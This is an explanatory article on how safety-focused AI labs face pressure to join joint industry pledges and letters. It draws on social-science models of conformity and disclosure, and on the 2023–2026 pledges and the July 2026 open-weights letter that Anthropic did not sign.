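# Social pressure on safety-focused AI labs to join industry consensus positions

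## What joint industry positions are and which AI companies decline them

A joint industry position is a public statement, pledge or lobbying stance that several companies issue together. Older industries have issued them for decades. AI companies began doing so in earnest in 2023, when the US government started collecting safety promises from frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. No law requires a lab to join, but a holdout, meaning a company that declines a position most of its peers have accepted, may lose industry allies, customers or the patience of officials. The worry is that these losses could push a lab that presents itself as more careful than the rest to weaken its positions to whatever its peers can agree on.

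### The labs and the "safety-focused" label

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also train frontier models. The same lists also include Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud computing as well as models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that much of the industry uses for training.

A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab that presents reducing severe AI risk as a central purpose. The term usually refers to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to pace its development of frontier models. In September 2026, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no voice on that subject was louder than his.

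Critics dispute whether Anthropic deserves the label "safety-focused", or deserves it alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish policies on severe risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, admits only firms that can document a safety record, including review processes that may delay or suspend a release. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside Anthropic. Critics also point out that Anthropic builds and sells the technology it warns about. After a White House meeting in September 2026, Amodei spoke of the need to win the AI race and to "win safely". The harshest charge is that Anthropic talks of danger to secure regulatory capture, through rules that would burden its rivals more than itself. A mission statement cannot settle these disputes, so the label is best used to describe how a lab presents itself.

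### Four forms of joint position

Joint positions differ in who writes them, what a signature commits a firm to and how easily outsiders can spot a refusal.

One or a few companies usually write an open letter and then collect signatures. Later signers accept the wording as written. Signing doesn't oblige a firm to do anything, and at worst the firm is embarrassed if it later argues the opposite. Refusing is highly visible, because the letter's main purpose is to show who signed, and reporters check the list for missing names. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Constantin (2026) put OpenAI's absence in the headline, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Three days later Anthropic was the only major lab that still hadn't signed, and Constantin (2026) devoted an article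 to it, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*.

A voluntary commitment is a promise by companies about their own conduct that no law requires and no regulator enforces. In AI, governments have usually convened the signers and announced the result, so the wording presumably reflects both what officials wanted and what company lawyers would accept. The force of such a promise is mostly moral, though in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive the public, which may include firms that break public promises about their products. Outsiders can see which companies signed but seldom know which ones the government asked, so it is hard to tell whether a missing company declined or was never invited.

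A trade association lobbies and speaks for companies in an industry, and its members may not have to sign its positions. Staff and member committees work out a position, and the association issues it on behalf of all members. Membership commits a firm to paying dues and letting the association speak for it, but hardly to agreeing with every word. If a firm objects in a meeting, the public learns of the disagreement only if the firm also contradicts the association openly or leaves.

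A standards body writes technical or management standards by an agreed procedure, usually one that seeks consensus among committee members. Compliance is optional unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. A firm can decline by objecting to the draft or by not adopting the finished standard, and few people outside the committee will notice. Standards for frontier AI are still at an early stage. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) highlighted that the companies behind the first White House pledge had promised to work with standards-setting bodies. More than two years later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) was still offering recommendations for future standards on frontier risk.

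The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning does not fit neatly into any of these forms. OpenAI disclosed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. But US law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The labs also wanted federal oversight at first, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan as saying that the labs then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.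 Without a law requiring membership, a lab could decline to join, just as it can decline to sign a letter.

### The pledges from 2023 onward

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris invited the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss AI risk. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta.

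The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

1. to test models by having insiders and outside experts attack them (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to whether a model could copy itself;
2. to work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. to guard unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, against theft;
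4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to mark AI-generated audio and images with watermarks or provenance data;
6. to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do;
7. to put research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy, high on the agenda;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. The companies intended all the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

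The commitments signed by seven companies said that model weights would be released "only when intended", but gave no guidance on how a company should decide when to release them. Ee and O'Brien noted this gap at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* and were not surprised by it. Meta had already released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, while most of the other signers were reluctant to do so, some citing the danger of misuse. All seven could sign a text that left the question open. The omission mattered in July 2026, when AI companies divided again, this time over open weights.

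Eight more companies made the pledge on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as a second round and does not suggest that any of them had refused in July. In the two months between, an outsider who had only the first list could not have known whether a missing company such as Nvidia had refused or had not yet signed.

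As part of the second July promise, companies agreed to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a US business league, a 501(c)(6) organisation. Member firms pay for it and their representatives sit on its board. According to its *Our mission* page, it does not lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, used a broader definition when the Forum was new, telling Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying.

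Since then, the Frontier Model Forum has done mostly technical work. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, which is tiny compared with its members' budgets. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who copy their models by harvesting the outputs.

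Even so, the Forum produces something close to joint positions. Four of the six board members listed in its annual report hold policy or public-affairs posts at their companies. Its May 2025 brief set out an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A consensus of that kind has no list of signatures, so the public could not guess from a missing name whether one of the six firms had doubts about the threshold.

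The next large pledge came on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, lists 16 original signers. They included all seven companies from the White House announcement of July 2023, as well as Cohere and IBM from the second round. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. This made the group far more international than the White House's. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists further additions up to February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 signers, including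 Nvidia.

The Seoul commitments went further than the White House ones. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks, before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable, explain how safeguards would keep the model below them, and state what the company would do if a model crossed one. The signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep it below the thresholds, a condition the White House text does not include.

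However, the companies kept considerable discretion. Each would set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and could later change its approach if it publicly explained why. A strict lab and a lenient one could both sign in good faith and end up with very different policies. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, maintained by the AI evaluation group METR, lists published frameworks from at least ten of the original 16 companies.

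The most recent pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed at the end of September 2026 after a roundtable with President Trump. The four-point plan is built around internal controls and independent audits. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noted that this list omitted the Federal Trade Commission, the one agency with an obvious way to treat a broken promise as deception.

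### Three kinds of pressure

Accounts of these episodes often describe a lab as "under pressure" without identifying who applied the pressure. The phrase covers three quite different things.

Social pressure is the threat of losing standing among peers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said after the September 2026 roundtable that developers were "moving together as one", a remark that could have made any absent company look like a holdout. Competitive pressure is the threat of losing market share. Even if nobody wishes it harm, a lab that tests for longer or holds a product back may lose customers to a lab that does neither. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blamed "race dynamics" of this sort for unsafe decisions at frontier labs. State pressure comes from governments, which can cancel contracts, threaten new rules or restrict a product. Anthropic has faced state pressure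 directly. The National (2026) described the White House as professing deregulation while taking a regulatory approach to Anthropic, which had refused to remove protections from its technology. Constantin recounted that Washington pulled the company's Fable 5 model in June 2026.

In practice, social, competitive and state pressure mix. A company considering the White House pledge in July 2023 faced both an administration that was promising new laws and the prospect that its main rivals would sign without it. One way to distinguish the pressures is to ask who could end them. Pressure is social if other companies and the people who write about them could end it, competitive if customers could, and state pressure if officials could. Some cases in later sections involve more than one kind, and the kind of pressure changes what a concession means. For example, a lab that drops a safeguard because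 a rival ships faster is responding to competition rather than disapproval, so warmer relations with its peers would not have saved the safeguard.

A company that declines a joint position is not always more cautious than the signers. Meta declined in 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying the code went too far. Other companies decline because they find a statement too relaxed about risk. Anthropic's absence from the open-weights letter is a less clear case. The letter defended a practice that several labs had avoided for fear of misuse, but Anthropic did not take up the opposite policy. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that, within days of the letter, both Anthropic and Nvidia, one of its leading signers, had opposed such bans.

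## Why companies sign statements they only partly agree with

A company rarely agrees with every line of a text that someone else wrote. It signs anyway if staying off the list would hurt it more than endorsing the parts it dislikes, and the harm from staying off depends heavily on what other companies do. Sociologists, economists and psychologists had explained much of this before frontier labs existed, but they were writing about riots, shops, television stations and chemical plants, so their work applies to AI labs only by analogy.

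### Thresholds for joining

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled choices between two options where the benefits and drawbacks of each depend on how many other people choose it. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must act before that person thinks the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks and joins in. The main example was a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. In a strike, teachers without tenure risk more by walking out in a small group, so Granovetter expected them to wait for more colleagues to strike than tenured teachers would.

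Granovetter described gains and losses only in general terms. For companies, a simple version uses two quantities. The first, *c*, is what a firm loses by endorsing a text it partly rejects, such as staff goodwill or bargaining power in a later policy fight. The second, *P*, is the penalty for being the only firm missing from the list. If the penalty grows in proportion to the share of peers who have signed, a firm faces half of *P* when half its peers have signed. The firm signs once that share multiplied by *P* is at least *c*, so its threshold is *c*/*P*. A firm with no objection to the text has a threshold of 0 and signs even if no one else has. If *c* is greater than *P*, the threshold is above 1 and the firm doesn't sign even when all its peers have.

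Suppose five firms, A to E, each sign a statement once the share of the other four that have signed reaches a threshold. Their thresholds are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A signs unprompted, which brings the share for B to 0.25, so B signs too. C then signs at a share of 0.5 and D at 0.75. E signs once all four others have, although it objects to the text far more than A does.

If B's threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3, A still signs, but 0.25 is no longer enough for B or anyone else, so A is the only signatory. If B's threshold stays at 0.2 and E's rises to 1.1 instead, everyone except E signs.

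An organiser could get all five signatures by raising the penalty, without changing anyone's mind about the text. If the letter has stalled because B's threshold is 0.3, a penalty 20% larger would lower that threshold to 0.25, and B and then the remaining companies would sign. If E is the only holdout, with a threshold of 1.1, a penalty 10% larger is enough.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, so the first person breaks a window, the next joins in, and eventually everyone riots. If the person whose threshold is 1 were replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the riot would stop at one broken window. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, though the two are almost identical. Granovetter concluded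 that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Similarly, a long list of signatures doesn't show that an industry nearly agrees, and a letter that only one firm signed might have been signed by every firm if one other had been slightly more willing.

This result doesn't depend on evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 out of 100. When people's thresholds were fairly similar, the riot ended with about six people at most. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, even though the average was unchanged. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in collective action to its distribution. For an organiser, how much the typical firm likes a letter therefore matters less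 than whether some firm is ready to sign at each stage.

Some peers also count for more than others. Suppose 48 out of 100 people have joined a riot, and an onlooker has a threshold of 50%. If they are all strangers, the onlooker stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of whom have joined, and the onlooker counts friends double, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the onlooker joins. An AI lab might likewise give extra weight to a signature from the company that sells it chips or cloud computing.

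The evidence for threshold models is suggestive at best. Granovetter described a test by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and predicted the outcome in the other five. When the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those from ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, the predictions were far better, and many were close to 100% accurate. Granovetter was still cautious, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices. The data on AI labs are much poorer. There are few firms and few statements, and inferring a firm's threshold from when it signed is circular unless something else predicts when it signs. Organisers also tend to publish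 all the names at once, so a firm deciding whether to join may know who else has agreed only from what the organiser tells it.

### What observers infer from a missing name

Part of the penalty for holding out comes from the conclusions outsiders draw, which can be harsh. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that could hold up to 100. The seller cannot lie but may say as little as they like. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same logic, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Every seller with apples in the box gains by speaking, so only a seller with an empty box stays quiet.

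Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data but not misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

A firm missing from a joint position may not be hostile to it. These results would imply that it is if applied directly, but they depend on conditions that signatures don't fully meet. In the apple-box case, statements are true, easy to check and free to make. A company can sign a letter without meaning it, and signing has a drawback for a firm that shares the aim but dislikes the wording. Grossman also considered products for which verifiable statements would cost more than the difference in value between the best and the worst. Buyers then treat all sellers alike, unless sellers can offer something else, such as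 a warranty.

Milgrom assumed that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding something, and also examined buyers who can absorb only a few facts. With these buyers, the seller reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes only that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. This much milder inference suits cases where companies ignore many statements and nobody expects them to answer every one.

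Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, covers the ground between these extremes. Start at even odds that a firm is hostile to a letter's aim, and assume that hostile firms never sign. If friendly firms sign with probability *s*, the chance that a silent firm is hostile is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *s*)) = 1 / (2 − *s*).

If 20% of friendly firms sign, this comes to 56%, barely above the starting point, and if 95% sign, it comes to 95%. If all of them sign, silence proves hostility, just as it proves the box is empty in the apple example. A firm could therefore stay silent for the same reason in each case and be judged very differently. Each friendly firm that signs to avoid suspicion also makes the remaining silence look worse, which raises *P* for the other firms and lowers their thresholds.

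The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If 95% of friendly firms sign, an observer who starts with a 10% estimate that a firm is hostile should raise it to 69% when the firm stays silent, compared with 95% for an observer who starts from even odds. Silence is weaker evidence of hostility when it is unclear who was invited. If organisers had approached only half of the friendly firms, and 95% of those signed, the estimate from even odds would be 66%.

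Hostile firms may also sign to hide their hostility. Suppose half of all firms are hostile, and 90% of hostile firms and 95% of friendly firms sign. A firm that signs then has a 51% chance of being friendly, up from 50%, while a firm that stays silent has a 67% chance of being hostile. Signing can therefore become almost worthless as evidence of agreement, even though refusing still makes a firm look hostile.

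A firm that doesn't sign can look less hostile by publishing its reasons, but only if a hostile firm would struggle to give the same ones. In the earlier example, a firm is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and 95% of friendly firms sign but no hostile ones do, so a firm that doesn't sign has a 95% chance of being hostile. Suppose that four in five of the friendly firms that don't sign publish a detailed account of what they would support instead. If hostile firms published such accounts just as often, the chance that a firm with a published account is hostile would still be 95%. If one hostile firm in ten did so, it would fall to 71%, and if only one in a hundred did, to 20%.

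General praise for a letter's goals is a weak defence for a firm that didn't sign it, because a firm hostile to those goals could say the same. Support for a specific policy is a stronger defence if a hostile firm would not want to be held to it. Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter, but within days it opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, which was a fairly specific position of this kind.

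### Imitation and shared reputation

Thresholds and Bayes' rule both treat a firm as knowing what it thinks. On a new question it may not, and copying respected peers is then an easy way to decide. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell made imitation part of a broader theory of why organisations in the same field grow alike, which DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), called isomorphism. They identified three processes:

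- coercive, where organisations give way to political influence or to doubts about their legitimacy;
- mimetic, where they respond to uncertainty by copying;
- normative, where shared professional training and standards lead them to similar choices.

DiMaggio and Powell wrote in *The Iron Cage Revisited* that organisations tend to copy those they "perceive to be more legitimate or successful". Believing that a peer is successful is enough to prompt copying, whether or not the copied practice caused the success.

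*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the case of WNET, New York's public television station. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding WNET relied on, and the station was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. It hired consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. Harrison also notes that organisations become more alike as employees move between them and as consultants recommend the same few standard models to different clients.

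Frontier labs have some of the same features. Staff move between them, governments watch them closely, and nobody can be sure of the right policy on a new capability. A lab's policy team might recommend signing a statement because serious companies sign such statements, even if nobody has threatened or pressed the lab to do so. The WNET case, though, involved reorganising departments, which is a bigger step than signing a letter. Because signing takes so little effort, labs may imitate each other more readily, but their signatures may also reveal less about how they will behave.

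Companies also have a reason to care about what their rivals say. In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that this commons arises when one firm's actions change how people judge another firm or the whole industry, and that it doesn't exist if observers can judge each firm on its own. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, an executive at Amoco, a rival oil company, complained that the public had painted Amoco "with the same brush". Earlier research had found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more on the stock market than the company making the recall.

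Barnett and King tested the idea on 735 firms with chemical operations in the United States between 1980 and 2000, measuring how share prices moved in the days after 92 industrial accidents. The firms responsible lost an average of about 1% of their expected value within five days, but the study focused on the harm to other chemical firms. That harm grew after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. It shrank after the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme whose first element focused on reassuring communities near chemical plants. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner, since earlier studies had found that they didn't cut their pollution any faster than non-members.

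A united statement may calm officials and customers, which benefits every firm, so companies have a motive to sign even when they only partly agree with the text. Signers also have a motive to press a holdout, particularly one that talks about danger, because a warning from one AI lab may lead the public to worry about all of them. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, treats industry reputation as a "weak link" public good, meaning one whose quality depends on the weakest contributor. Firms that see the problem this way will want every company to sign.

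A shared reputation can also give a careful firm good reason to stand apart, if outsiders already lump it together with rivals it considers reckless. Barnett and King note that membership of an industry scheme can distinguish better firms only under strict conditions, such as entry rules that are too demanding for poor performers and a credible check on compliance, usually by an outside auditor. Most open letters have neither. In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram studied the New York Clearing House Association, a body of banks, and argued that self-regulation can protect a shared reputation if it includes effective sanctions and can exclude firms. An AI lab that thinks it is safer than its peers would gain more from such a scheme than from a letter anyone can sign.

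### Public agreement and private doubt

When many firms sign to avoid a penalty, the public record can differ greatly from what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and developed the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition of it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", where a private preference is what a person would express without social pressure and a public preference is what the person conveys to others. Falsification can make widely disliked policies look popular. Lomasky's review of the book lists Kuran's cases, which include the long persistence of the Indian caste system and the abrupt collapse of Communist regimes in Eastern Europe.

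Thresholds help explain how a position can last for years and then vanish in weeks. If each person conforms because the others do, a few open defections make it easier for the next person to defect, and the process that built the consensus reverses. A joint industry position that rests on the same mechanism might be equally fragile, and outsiders would have little warning of its collapse.

Granovetter gave a smaller example from the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys didn't think it was right to break the law, or even particularly want to, but they joined in because none could admit this without losing status. Granovetter stressed that a threshold describes what a person will do, not what the person thinks is right. He also discussed "pluralistic ignorance", where people hide a choice because they believe few others share it. Several labs might privately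 dislike the same clause in a draft, each assuming that no other lab did.

Kuran's distinction is harder to apply to a company than to a person because a firm has no single private opinion. Its researchers may dislike a statement that its sales staff welcome, and the final position may be a compromise that nobody holds privately. Pollsters can detect preference falsification among individuals by giving them credible anonymity, but answers from a survey of five frontier labs would not stay anonymous for long. The best evidence is usually indirect and comes from what a company lobbies for on its own, what it writes in its own policies, or what emerges later from leaked or subpoenaed messages. If these contradict the joint position, the company probably signed for reasons other than agreement.

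### Asch's experiments on standing alone

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on whether people will contradict a unanimous group. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes how he seated a student among several others who were secretly working for the experimenter. Each person in turn said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People judging alone got this wrong less than 1% of the time. In 12 of the 18 rounds, however, all the others gave the same wrong answer before the student spoke.

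The 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers in those rounds, though about a quarter of them never did. A single opponent had almost no effect, two produced errors in 13.6% of answers, and three in 31.8%. Adding more people made little difference. Unanimity mattered much more than the size of the majority. When one confederate gave the right answer, subjects went wrong only about a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group. If that confederate later joined the majority, errors rose sharply again.

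Asch's experiments are weak evidence that one other holdout would make it far easier for a lab to refuse a statement, though that may be true. His subjects had seconds to answer, knew nobody in the room and could not negotiate over the lines. A company has days or weeks, lawyers, and often the chance to ask for different wording. Its executives can also find allies among their colleagues, so the lab may be alone in its industry without any of its decision-makers feeling alone. But the subjects risked only embarrassment, which an ally helps with, whereas a company may have contracts at stake. Having an ally does little for a company that is losing customers.

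Even in the laboratory, most answers were correct, so the results show considerable independence as well as conformity. In later experiments on minority influence, consistent dissenters sometimes swayed the majority.

### When the majority may be right

Firms that act alike are not necessarily influencing one another. Granovetter quotes Max Weber's example of pedestrians who all open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. Several labs might likewise sign a statement on the same day because the same new evidence convinced each of them. If most people would act the same way whatever others did, their thresholds (the share of others who must act before they do) are close to 0% or 100%, and a threshold model adds little.

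A firm can also learn from its peers. Granovetter imagined a traveller in an unfamiliar town who finds a restaurant nearly empty at seven on a Saturday evening and decides to eat elsewhere. This is sensible, because other people's choices are evidence about the food. Labs have test results, security incidents and customer data that they don't publish, so a lab that disagrees with all its peers should consider that they may know something it doesn't. A safety-focused lab that treated every change of position as surrender could never correct a mistake.

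How much a dissenter should revise its view depends on whether the others judged for themselves. Suppose firm E from the earlier example gives a letter's central claim a 20% chance of being true, and each of its four peers is right about such claims 60% of the time. If all four endorsed the claim after examining it independently, E should raise its estimate to 56%. But in the example, only A signed on its own judgement of the text, while B, C and D signed because others had. Their signatures add no evidence, so E should raise its estimate only to 27%. Economists call this an information cascade when the followers sincerely believe that those ahead of them know better. The public list of signatures is the same in both cases, so E would learn more by asking its peers what they had found than by counting their signatures.

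## The open-weights letter of July 2026 and the one frontier lab that did not sign

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to closed models, had not signed the open-weights letter when it came out in July 2026. OpenAI and Google signed within three days. Anthropic never signed, although Dario Amodei published a reply that agreed with much of the letter.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of restrictions

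On 16 July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), it scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model from 27 July.

Four days after the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again trying to keep such models out of the country. Over the previous year, officials had considered blacklisting several Chinese labs, issuing a security advisory, making American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches, and writing new supply-chain rules. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all of these ideas, but some of those colleagues had since left. One source expected something "slower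 and more durable" than an outright ban, such as procurement rules and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models.

That week Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Moonshot denied this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, but he also said, as The Next Web reported, that the administration supported open-source models and objected only to theft. A speaker in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. Officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open.

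American companies disagreed about whether to restrict Chinese AI models. On 23 July, Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quoted an OpenAI executive warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the Chinese models "excellent". Nearly 200 startups asked the White House not to restrict them, and one founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" if it did. OpenAI's own statements were mixed. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the same day that "having more models is a good thing", as Forlini reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

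### From 25 signers to more than 270

The letter came out on Friday 24 July. The copy that Nvidia hosts, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, as well as venture capital firms and non-profits such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

Some executives whose companies were not on the list of signatories praised the letter at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "glad to see" the support for open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Elon Musk gave Huang "full support", although SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, was not on the list. SpaceX's absence that Friday therefore did not mean opposition, and OpenAI's probably did not either.

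OpenAI seems to have signed the letter before Google. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed but Google had not yet. Google and SpaceX had signed by Monday 27 July.

Reports of the total differ mainly because journalists counted on different days:

- Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) gave 50 signers early on 27 July, with Amazon and Anthropic still missing.
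- PPC Land (2026) gave 77. Its wording dates all 77 signatures to 24 July, which the original list of 25 rules out, so the figure must reflect a later version.
- Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August, by which time Amazon had signed.
- Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the company's own copy of the letter, gives "more than 270" as of 3 August.

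The often-quoted figure of 235 signatories is not the final count. The list grew more than tenfold in ten days, though many of the later signatories were small software companies with few models of their own. The handful of frontier labs mattered far more to Anthropic's position. After OpenAI and Google signed, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined.

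### Who organised the letter and what they stood to gain

The letter has no named author. Shepard's (2026) Bloomberg report, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, credits a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Willison described Microsoft as having "shepherded" the text, and Microsoft certainly managed the list of signatures. Huang was the letter's most visible promoter and used his first post on X to share it.

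The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a later New York Times report on some of the organising behind the scenes. According to that report, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to lock in their lead, and worked out a counter-argument through private messages, phone calls and video conferences. If this account is right, Google was part of the campaign before its name was on the letter.

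Most of the signers had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more models are in use, and it benefits particularly from open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) explained that many buyers who run open models on their own servers or on regional clouds have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's. Forlini added that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big Nvidia customers, were trying to depend less on the company.

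A week earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had warned businesses that they were "paying twice" for models from labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, once in fees and again by handing over the know-how that made the models useful (Fortune, 2026). The letter's promise of customer control directly addresses that complaint.

The model developers on the first list, including Meta and Mistral, already published weights, so broad restrictions might have applied to their own products. Replit, which sells software tools built on other companies' models, wanted cheaper suppliers. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

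Google had an open-weight model family, Gemma, with more than 300 million downloads. OpenAI's interest in signing is harder to see, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and cheap open models could reduce its profit margins. Forlini guessed that OpenAI feared federal officials would decide which models companies could offer. OpenAI had already had to work "very closely with the government", in Brockman's words, before releasing a model in June.

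### What the signers argued

The letter makes claims about access, competition, customer control, safety and distillation. Throughout, it compares open-weight AI to the open-source software that runs most of the internet.

On access, the signers argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. This is broadly true, but downloading a model is much easier than running it. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. A small company would usually have to rent hardware or pay someone else to run the model. The signers partly acknowledged this by asking the government to expand access to computing power.

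The competition argument is that many firms can adapt and sell the same open model, which pushes down prices for models, cloud services and applications. Open weights also give customers control, because a business with its own copy can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and keep using it if the supplier raises prices or withdraws the product.

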